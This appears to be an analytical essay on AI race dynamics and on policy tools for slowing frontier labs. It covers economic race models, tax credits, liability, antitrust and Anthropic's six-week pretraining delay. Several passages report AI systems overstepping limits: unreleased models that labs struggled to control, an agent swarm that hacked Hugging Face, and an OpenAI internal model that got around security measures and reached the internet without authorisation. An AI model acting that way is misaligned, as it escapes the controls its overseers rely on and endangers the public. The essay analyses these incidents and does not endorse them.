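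## If only smaller labs are bound, what happens to restraint at the frontier?

If the claim is right, a scheme of rewards would persuade smaller labs, but not the leaders, to delay their models. That would reduce total risk only if weaker models can also cause a catastrophe, or if the leaders hurry because smaller labs are close behind. But slowing the smaller labs would probably do little to slow the leaders, whose closest rivals are mostly each other.

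### Where the danger comes from

In an example with invented figures, four follower labs trail one leader by three months. The scheme makes each follower delay its next model by three months, but the leader doesn't delay. Under each assumption, the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year starts at 12 percent.

If only the strongest model is dangerous, all 12 percentage points come from the leader, and the followers' delay changes nothing.

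Now assume that any model is dangerous once it passes a fixed level of capability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a virus, and that each such model adds a quarter of a percentage point of risk for every month it exists. The leader reaches the level on January 1, so its model exists for 12 months of the year. The four followers reach it on April 1, so their models exist for nine months each, which brings the total to 48 months and the risk to 12 percent. If the followers wait until July 1, the total falls to 36 months and the risk to 9 percent. If only the leader waited three months, the risk would fall only to 11.25 percent, because the delay would apply to one model instead of four.

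Finally, assume the leader's model is dangerous because the leader cuts its testing short to stay ahead. Each extra month of testing would lower the risk by one percentage point. The followers' delay gives the leader three more months, but the leader decides how to use them.

| Source of the danger | Risk before | Risk after the followers delay |
|---|---|---|
| Only the strongest model | 12% | 12% |
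| Any model past a fixed capability | 12% | 9% |
| Pressure on the leader | 12% | 9% if it tests for all three extra months, 11% if for one, 12% if for none |

The fall to 9 percent for models past a fixed capability may not last. By July all five models exist, and each adds as much risk per month as it would have without the delay. The delay has a lasting benefit only if somebody uses the time, for example to fix software flaws the models could exploit. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AIs above a specified capability. By that definition, a rule for followers alone would not pace the frontier, because the leader would reach the specified capability on the same day as it would without the rule.

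### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give a good public measure of the gap. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the scores of major open models, on an index that tracks models over time, with the dates when a publicly available closed model first scored as high. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models were also two to six months behind when they came out.

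Other measures give gaps in or slightly above that range. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer gap for cyber capabilities, where the best open model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. These gaps are short compared with the years it might take to secure old software or build up vaccine production.

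If any model past a fixed capability is dangerous, open weights make a follower's model more worrying, because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are public and users can train away the safeguards. But an American scheme for small labs would hardly affect the two developers at the top of Raschka's list. Moonshot is in China, and Amazon is one of the richest companies anywhere. The scheme's rewards would work only on labs that need them, and a lab can trail in capability without being short of money.

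### Why labs go faster than they would together

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how three identical labs put pressure on each other during a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses only what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. It spends another 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

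A lab that spends less on capability research reaches dangerous capability levels later, though not in proportion, because its computing power keeps growing. Halving capability research's share from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival from 18 months to about 22. The lab then knows more about safety when it reaches each dangerous level, but it also stays at each level longer. With the figures the model uses, the extra knowledge lowers risk more than the extra time raises it, so going slower is safer.

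The first labs to arrive have a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the future profits of all of them. Each lab therefore tries to maximise

(chance of no catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (Π·p + B),

where *T* is its arrival date in months, *r* is a monthly discount rate of 0.25 percent, *p* is its chance of winning the prize Π, and *B* is what the company is worth without the prize.

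Suppose the labs could all wait one more month. If they decided together, they would wait whenever the delay cut the hazard by more than 0.25 percent, which is what a month's wait costs them. (Hazard here is the risk added up over time, and is close to the probability of catastrophe when both are small.) The prize would not matter, because one of them will win it anyway. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs a cut three times as large. It also loses some of its chance at the prize. It waits only if the cut is more than

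N·r + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

*N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The threshold is 33 times what it would be if the labs decided together, and most of the difference comes from the prize.

The racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The best common rule nearly stops this research, cutting it to 0.06 percent, and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6 percent. If the rule may delay arrival by at most a year, it can lower the chance only to 47 percent.

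Adding labs makes the race faster. In the model, going from two labs to four raises the threshold from 5.0 to 10.6 percent, the share of computing power each lab spends on research from 11 to 95 percent (the model's maximum), and the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 81 percent. These figures assume that an extra lab does not add to the industry's hazard at a given speed. If it does, each lab may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases the paper reports.

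In the model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, open source slows them all to the pace a common rule would set, without anyone enforcing one. No lab can get ahead, and each lab's research moves all of them towards danger, so each takes the whole hazard into account. Real labs, however, publish late, keep some research private and have foreign rivals who read what they publish. The model also assumes that the catastrophe comes from a developer losing control of its AI. If the danger is instead that an amateur makes a virus, publishing everything could make matters worse.

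The 75 percent is an input from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. When the model starts from 25 percent instead, a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, and a lab deciding alone has a threshold about 7 times the common one. The labs still race, but each has less to gain from an agreement.

### Restraining some labs and not others

If one of the three labs adopts the near-stop alone, its two rivals cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, because they are still competing with each other. The risk falls to 57 percent, and this drop is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

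A scheme that bound only followers would restrain several labs and leave one or a few free. Solving the same equations for two restrained labs and one free lab gives these rough results.

| Rule for two of the labs | Research share the free lab chooses | Risk | Risk if all three follow the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive three months later (30% research) | 48% | 71% | 69% |
| 10% research | 37% | 60% | 52% |
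| Near-stop (0.06% research) | 4% | 17% | 6% |

If two labs nearly stopped, the third would slow down a great deal, because it could take twice as long as before and still finish years ahead. This is the strongest argument for binding followers, but it depends on two conditions that a selective incentive is unlikely to meet.

The near-stop would mean giving up almost all capability research. In the earlier example, a $100 million package was enough to buy a three-month delay from a small lab, but a delay that short barely affects the free lab, and it doesn't help much even when all three labs delay. To persuade a lab to stop competing altogether, a government would have to pay roughly what the lab is worth.

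The three labs in the model are also equally capable, so the two that stop are the free lab's only serious rivals, as OpenAI and Google are to Anthropic. Stopping two labs that were already well behind would take much less pressure off the leader, because it had less reason to fear them.

An older model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives an even sharper version of this result. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking less care. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

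Suppose all the teams know each other's capability, and the second team trails the first by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can draw level only by choosing *s* − Δ. Winning that way would be worth *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It gives up the chase when

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1, where Δ is its gap over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Holding the second team back until the gap is 0.2 lowers the chance to 60 percent. Holding back the third team changes nothing, because the leader's choice depends only on its gap over the second.

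With more teams, the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2 and enmity is 1, the formula gives a disaster probability of 42 percent for two teams and 67 percent for five. But Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams make a disaster less likely if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

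In the 2013 model, the race is a single contest that one team wins permanently, which is a poor description of today's market. But its point about the second team still seems right. A scheme that slowed Mistral and Cohere would not change the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Does a wider lead make the leader safer?

If a scheme did slow a leader's closest rivals, the leader would be further ahead. In both race models, a leader takes more care when its lead grows. Askell and colleagues similarly note that a front-runner in a continuing race has less reason to trade safety for speed when its lead is larger.

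Fudenberg and Koh give a reason to doubt this. In their model, the leader may pause to let the follower catch up, but an immediate pause is less attractive if a slower follower makes the wait longer. The models differ partly because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model go faster only to win, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's, a more capable AI earns more money even if no rival is near. A leader with a long lead therefore still has a reason to keep going.

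AI companies probably have both competitive and financial reasons to hurry. Anthropic wants to stay ahead of OpenAI, but it also has large fixed bills and customers who pay more for better models. If OpenAI slowed down, that would remove only the competitive reason.

A wide lead could also give the leader too much power. Askell and colleagues point out that if AI progress becomes extremely rapid, the gaps between companies will probably grow, and a company far ahead could use its lead to undermine its competitors. Amodei argues in the second part of his essay that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If so, a wider lead gives one company more of those choices. Karpf thinks Amodei already has too much power, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

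If only the followers were bound, buyers would also lose influence over the leader, which could make the leader harder to bind later. For example, if rewards had held back OpenAI, Google and xAI, the Pentagon would have found Claude harder to replace.

The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider how long the lead is. An extra three months is long enough for more testing but too short to make a leader irreplaceable. The leader would have plenty of time to be careful if it had an extra three years, but few outsiders could make it use that time well.

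### Conditional benefits as a barrier to entry

Conditional rewards can also keep new companies out. Suppose labs that meet a safety standard get 20 percent off their computing bill, and meeting the standard costs $4 million a year in legal and engineering work. A lab that spends $150 million a year on computing saves $30 million, so it complies. A new lab that spends $15 million would save only $3 million, so it declines. It then pays 25 percent more for each chip-hour than its established rival, and may never grow large enough for the discount to cover the cost of meeting the standard.

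This objection is strongest when a lab can't do business without the benefit. If every large customer demands insurance, and every insurer demands an audit, then the audit works like a licence. The objection is weak for a programme such as free public computing time, which helps new labs more than established ones.

Established companies also have a reason to ask for standards they already meet. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents and their profits. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture, which means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. A standard can be good for both safety and Anthropic's market share, so the company's motives don't settle whether the standard is worth adopting. Its details matter more, especially the fixed cost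 and who writes the conditions.

In most of the race models, keeping new labs out makes a catastrophe less likely. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, preventing a fourth lab from entering would keep the risk at 75 percent instead of 81. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. If the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect to lose from achieving AGI. In that case, mergers can help in some settings, but so can the entry of a cautious public developer.

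These results don't justify a barrier by themselves. A high fixed cost keeps out careful labs along with careless ones, and the models behind the results leave out much of what customers gain from competition, such as lower prices. A government could avoid most of the problem by paying new labs' compliance costs or by exempting them until their AI models reach a certain capability. An exemption based on revenue would be riskier, because a lab with little revenue can still train a model only months behind the best.

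### Models that never go on sale

A leading lab can escape many conditions by not releasing a model. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The companies have struggled to control the models in tests, and people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

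Customers and government buyers can attach conditions to the products they buy, but they have little influence over a model that nobody sells. Suppose a lab agrees to delay the release of its next model for three months, and meanwhile uses it to speed up its own research by half. The lab makes four and a half months of progress in that time, so it builds the following model sooner even though the public gets this one later. If only the strongest models are dangerous, such a delay could increase the risk.

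Conditions on release also bind small labs more because a start-up usually has to show investors or customers its new model before its money runs out. Anthropic has plenty of cash and can sell its older models while it uses a newer one internally. If the conditions become expensive to meet, a leader can afford to keep a new model in-house for longer.

Mills attributes several serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A spokesperson for Anthropic told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said the company had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow more work on security. No outside reward seems to have prompted this restraint by a frontier lab. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but these would not necessarily slow its internal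 work.

Internal models also make the gap between leaders and followers hard to measure. Raschka counts his 93 days from the release of a closed model, and he warns that labs may have reached the same score earlier in private. If Anthropic had used a model internally for four months before releasing it, the open models would be about seven months behind. A leader that knew this would feel less pressure from followers than the public figures suggest, but it would not know what unreleased models its closest rivals had.

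In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, because a leader that sees a rival close behind takes more risks. But Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy makes mutual restraint harder. In their model, firms can watch each other and respond, so a firm that breaks an agreement to go slowly has to expect its rival to start racing too. If new capabilities stay hidden for a while, the cheater can build a lead before anyone notices.

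An agreement can survive more secrecy when the danger is greater. At low risk, the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model race even if the lag before hidden progress comes to light is short, and at high risk they hold back however long the lag is. In between, the agreement lasts only if the lag is short enough. If we take the growth, discount and safety figures from one of their examples and assume that the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the longest lag the firms can tolerate is about seven times as long at a hazard rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Two labs that each suspect the other of holding a much stronger model could therefore keep to a slowdown only if both thought the danger was severe.

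## What could bind the leading labs instead?

A fixed reward that persuades a small lab to wait means little to a company with $50 billion in revenue. Governments have tools whose effect grows with the company, such as tax credits, fines set as a share of revenue, liability for harm, and the power to keep a product off the market. So far they have mostly used these to make leading labs publish and report, not slow down. Two leading labs held back training in late 2026 without an outside reward, OpenAI after a security failure and Anthropic as what it said was a precaution.

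### Rewards that grow with spending

A tax credit lowers a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on some activity. With a 20 percent credit for safety research, a small lab that spends $8 million on it would save $1.6 million, and a leading lab that spends $2 billion would save $400 million. The research would become a fifth cheaper for both, so the leading lab would have as much reason as the small one to do more of it.

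The United States already gives a tax credit for research, but a company without taxable profits has to save most of it for later years. Many AI labs lose money, so a safety credit on the same terms would mainly help Google and Meta. The government could fix this by paying the credit in cash. Stopping companies from relabelling ordinary work as safety research would be harder, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Limiting the credit to published research or outside testing would help, but a company would still earn it by spending money rather than by delaying its models.

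A government could instead make a larger credit conditional on delay. The large lab in the earlier example needed a net benefit of $3 billion to hold back a model for three months. If it spent $25 billion a year on compute, a 12 percent credit would be enough. A small lab that spent $150 million would receive $18 million for a delay that cost it $10 million, so it would accept too. But taxpayers would be giving one rich company $3 billion to wait three months, and they would be subsidising the chips that labs use to race each other.

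A levy would avoid both problems. The government could charge every lab 12 percent of its compute spending, including the cost of chips it owns, and refund the money to labs that wait. Each lab would have the same incentive to wait as with the credit, because avoiding a $3 billion loss is worth as much as gaining $3 billion. The labs would presumably lobby much harder against a levy than against a credit.

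### Laws that apply above a certain size

Three laws on powerful AI models already exempt most small developers from their main duties.

| Law | Who has the full duties | Start | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations that had over $500 million in revenue the year before | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same compute and revenue thresholds | January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
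| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk because training took more than 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American fines are tiny for a leading lab. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The maximum European fine is more serious, at 3 percent of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion. That is still less than half of the $4 billion in sales that Anthropic might lose through a three-month delay. The European Commission can also make a developer restrict or withdraw a model. If a large lab earned a fifth of its $50 billion in Europe, losing that market for a year would cost it $10 billion, more than twice as much as the delay.

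None of these laws sets a fixed waiting period. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a plan for catastrophic risks and follow it. If the plan includes a promise to stop training at some danger level, the developer must either keep the promise or change the plan, and publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days. The New York legislature went further in 2025 and passed a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and lowered the maximum fine, which had been $30 million.

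Compute is an imperfect measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. A revenue threshold exempts labs that sell nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence. These gaps matter if a follower's model can cause a catastrophe, but they matter less for binding the leaders, which can't stay below the thresholds and remain leaders. A lab could avoid the European rules by withholding its models from Europe, as Meta did with some models in 2024, but an American lab can't easily leave the United States.

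### Liability for harm

Liability grows with a company's assets, so in the earlier comparison only the lab worth $200 billion improved its security. Liability therefore binds leaders more than small labs, whereas under the argument rewards should do the opposite.

Liability works poorly for catastrophes, which no lab could pay for. Thomas discusses one solution, which is to charge labs extra for near misses. Suppose that one in every 1,000 accidents of a certain kind causes $10 trillion of harm, and the rest are near misses that cause almost none. A lab worth $1 trillion would leave $9 trillion of the damage unpaid. If courts charged the lab about $9 billion for each near miss, its expected payments would roughly equal the expected harm.

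Such a charge would change the large lab's decision in the earlier example. There, a three-month delay lowered the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, which would also mean about one fewer near miss. The lab would save $9 billion in near-miss charges on top of the $1 billion it already counted, more than the $4 billion the delay would cost.

American courts could hardly impose charges this large today. The Supreme Court has said punitive damages should seldom be ten or more times the compensation for actual harm, and here they might be thousands of times that amount. Thomas adds that someone would have to define a near miss and set the damages, either in a permanent statute or through years of court cases. By then the technology would have changed. Regulators might do better with administrative fines, but they too would have to estimate how close an accident came to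 disaster.

Protection from liability can also serve as a selective incentive. Thomas describes a California bill, SB 813, under which licensed private bodies would verify AI companies, and verified companies would receive some protection in court. That protection is worth more to a lab with more to lose, so even a leader might accept strict conditions for it. But a lab with legal protection has less reason to be careful about anything the verifier doesn't check. Amodei opposes this kind of bargain, writing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

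Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that rule, a lab that moves fast but follows good safety practices may owe nothing, unless courts decide that reasonable care includes slowing down. Courts can set a higher standard than the industry's usual practice, as a federal appeals court did in 1932 when it held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios, although few tugs had them. A lawyer suing a lab that rushed could similarly point to a competitor that waited.

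### Restricting exports and releases

Governments can stop a company from sending a model abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration decided to require export licences for the weights of closed models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department can also notify a single company by letter that a product needs a licence. It did this to Nvidia in April 2025 over a chip designed for China, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion. A government could restrict a leading lab the same way, without writing a general rule.

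Officials have also pressed Anthropic over who gets its models. In April 2026 the company released its Mythos model only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give more organisations access. Such pressure works on a leader because its models are the ones officials worry about and it has many other dealings with the government.

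In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, Siegler (2026) compared the mood in the industry to a caution flag in motor racing, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake. He wrote that the labs had not formally agreed to slow down, but that the White House's plan to vet models before wide release could have that effect.

Officials could abuse this power for other ends, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic for keeping limits on military use. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would make this harder. Restrictions on release also leave a lab free to use a model internally, and export controls don't affect sales at home. To slow development itself, the government would need the power to stop a lab from training a model or using it for research.

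### Agreements among the leaders

The leading labs could restrain each other. If they agree to wait, each lab's reward is that its competitors wait too, and that reward is worth most to the lab with the largest lead to protect. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that his company had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

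American competition law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reasons for them, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, warns that a court could see a joint pause as a restriction on output, a classic antitrust offence. If three labs agree to hold back their next models, customers have to keep paying for the old ones.

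The agreement may be illegal even if its motive is good. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

Lehane said the three labs did not need an exemption to coordinate on safety. He may be right about joint testing and warnings, but Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination on pacing are legally difficult and need government support. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on sale, possibly because they feared regulators would object to anything more. Felstead also records that Anthropic asked for official guidance on safety cooperation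 in 2024. That December, the authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed an exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Claims Journal reports that the proposal became part of an annual defence bill. The proposal would protect warnings but not a joint pause. Felstead would go further and amend a law that already reduces the legal risk of joint research but does not cover limits on output. His temporary, reviewable exception would cover pauses that reduce a specific risk, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability.

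The labs could abuse such an exception by calling a convenient slowdown a safety measure, especially if demand were weak or compute expensive. An outside evaluator could decide whether the danger was real and help each lab check that the others had stopped. As in the race models, labs that can hide their progress find it harder to trust each other.

### A body that leaders must join

Thomas proposes a self-regulatory organisation that every large AI developer would have to join. His model is FINRA, which regulates more than 3,000 American firms that trade securities. The industry pays for FINRA and helps write its rules, which a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves or rejects. A firm that FINRA expels can't simply keep operating without it, whereas a lab that left a mutual insurer could go back to paying its own losses.

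Congress would set the conditions for membership, which could combine compute, revenue and spending on AI research. The spending condition could catch a lab like Safe Superintelligence. Each member would have a seat on the board beside independent directors. The board could make minor changes to its tests at once, but larger changes would take months because they would require public comment and the agency's approval.

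In Thomas's example, a lab's new model scores above a danger threshold on a test of biological risk. The lab must then run further tests and submit the results before releasing the model. If the results are poor, it must reduce the risk or withhold the model. If it releases the model anyway, the body can suspend it, fine the lab and, in extreme cases, bar the lab from operating. Because every competitor would face the same rule, a careful lab would not lose customers to a member that skipped the tests.

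In a body with perhaps a dozen members, the leading labs would have much influence over the rules meant to restrain them. Thomas acknowledges this risk and wants strong independent directors, whistleblower protections and an agency willing to intervene. He adds that a dozen companies are easier to watch than 3,000, and that compliance costs won't keep out newcomers because frontier models already cost billions. His point about cost is convincing for the leaders but less so for a developer that comes close to the frontier on a small budget.

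Most of the rules Thomas suggests concern testing before release, so the body would also need authority over models that labs use only internally. Congress would have to create the body. In September, Claims Journal called the odds of any AI safety bill passing by the end of the year slim, and President Trump had just dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as "a hoax." Two months later, in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) described growing calls for restrictions and expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon.

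### What Anthropic delayed

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said Anthropic would use the time to better protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. He also said that no incident or credible worry had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if Anthropic wasn't satisfied by January.

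The company also made other changes, some of them earlier:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which postponed some launches, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.
- It limited the internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing, as Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports.
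- It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on more capable ones.
- It is moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security projects, after moving dozens in earlier months.

This is restraint, but Anthropic has limited what it gives up. It kept selling its existing models, including two it had released on November 9. Rojas found a footnote in which Amodei says that smaller-scale research continues and will make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic was also short of compute in the third quarter, so it could probably use some of the idle chips to serve customers.

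By the earlier estimate, a three-month delay might cost Anthropic about $3.4 billion in sales, so a six-week delay might cost about $1.7 billion, plus any customers lost to competitors. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. But in September he had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about a ninth of a year.

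Amodei also asked Congress for a law that would apply to every frontier company. Under his proposal, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and independent evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees. The government would block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

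His remaining proposal is a waiting period before a significantly stronger model can help build the next one. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) puts the wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days, compared with Anthropic's own 14. He wants the federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

### Why did Anthropic wait?

Conviction is a plausible explanation. Amodei had argued for slower progress in September, and the founders' voting control made it hard for outside investors to stop him. But he writes in the second essay that halting AI development is neither possible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. His convictions therefore support a short delay better than a long one.

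Fear of an accident may also have mattered, even without an incident at Anthropic. In September Amodei described an attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. METR then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

A leader can rationally wait for this reason alone. For the large lab in the earlier example, a six-week delay would cost about $2 billion, half as much as a three-month one. The company is worth $1 trillion, so the delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of ruin by 0.2 percentage points. If Amodei's fears are sincere, he could easily expect a larger reduction.

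Fear more clearly explains what OpenAI did. According to Lotz, the company delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security measures and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese news report on the two companies' statements.

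Anthropic also had a reputation to repair. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months, and that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They wanted a ban on using AI to build better AI. A few days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. Anthropic recruits people partly on its record of caution, so it has a strong private reason to answer such criticism. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't do it, and sometimes has no real choice.

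The share sale doesn't explain the delay well, because Anthropic's shares started trading on November 19, eleven days before it announced the delay. The company may have decided earlier, since training was due to begin in November, but investors in the offering bought their shares without knowing about the delay. If Anthropic had expected the news to raise the price, it would have had reason to announce the delay before the sale.

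Investors knew that Anthropic favoured slowing down in general. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* reported that the effect of the two companies' earlier pledges on their share offerings was still unclear, but that some customers were already worried.

Stock markets could still discourage later delays. Anthropic now has to report its revenue every quarter, and a fall in the share price would make its employees' stock worth less and competitors' offers more tempting. This time the shares rose, closing up 15.9 percent at $106.45 on the day of the announcement, compared with $83 in the offering. We can't infer from this that investors liked the delay, because a 15.9 percent rise adds $159 billion to the value of a $1 trillion company, far more than a six-week delay could plausibly be worth. Nolan also mentions unconfirmed rumours that weekend that Anthropic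 had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which some experts doubted.

### Can one lab's delay last?

A leading lab can take an occasional short delay without losing its lead. If Anthropic is three months ahead of its closest competitor, a six-week delay would halve that lead. A second six-week delay would end it, unless the competitor also slowed down. After that, waiting would mostly change which lab reached the next level of capability first, which is the reason Anthropic gave in June for not pausing alone.

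Competitors are sending mixed signals. Constantin reports that Google DeepMind, a day before Amodei's essay, credited AI's work on improving itself for the latest advance in its Gemini models. The next day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Such an agreement would face the antitrust problem, but OpenAI can also pause on its own, as it did in September.

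Labs can sometimes slow down together without an agreement. Competition law generally allows rivals to make the same choice independently, so OpenAI could lawfully respond to Anthropic's delay with one of its own. Amodei hopes for something like this, arguing that a leading company can pull the others towards safer practices, although he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Competitors have copied Anthropic's safety practices before, but most of those practices required giving up far less than a delay would.

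China limits how long even a joint American slowdown could last. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wants stricter export controls on chips to protect that lead. Four six-week delays would use up almost all of a six-month lead if Chinese labs kept going at the same speed. Those labs might also slow down, since they learn partly from American models, but neither Anthropic nor Congress can require them to.
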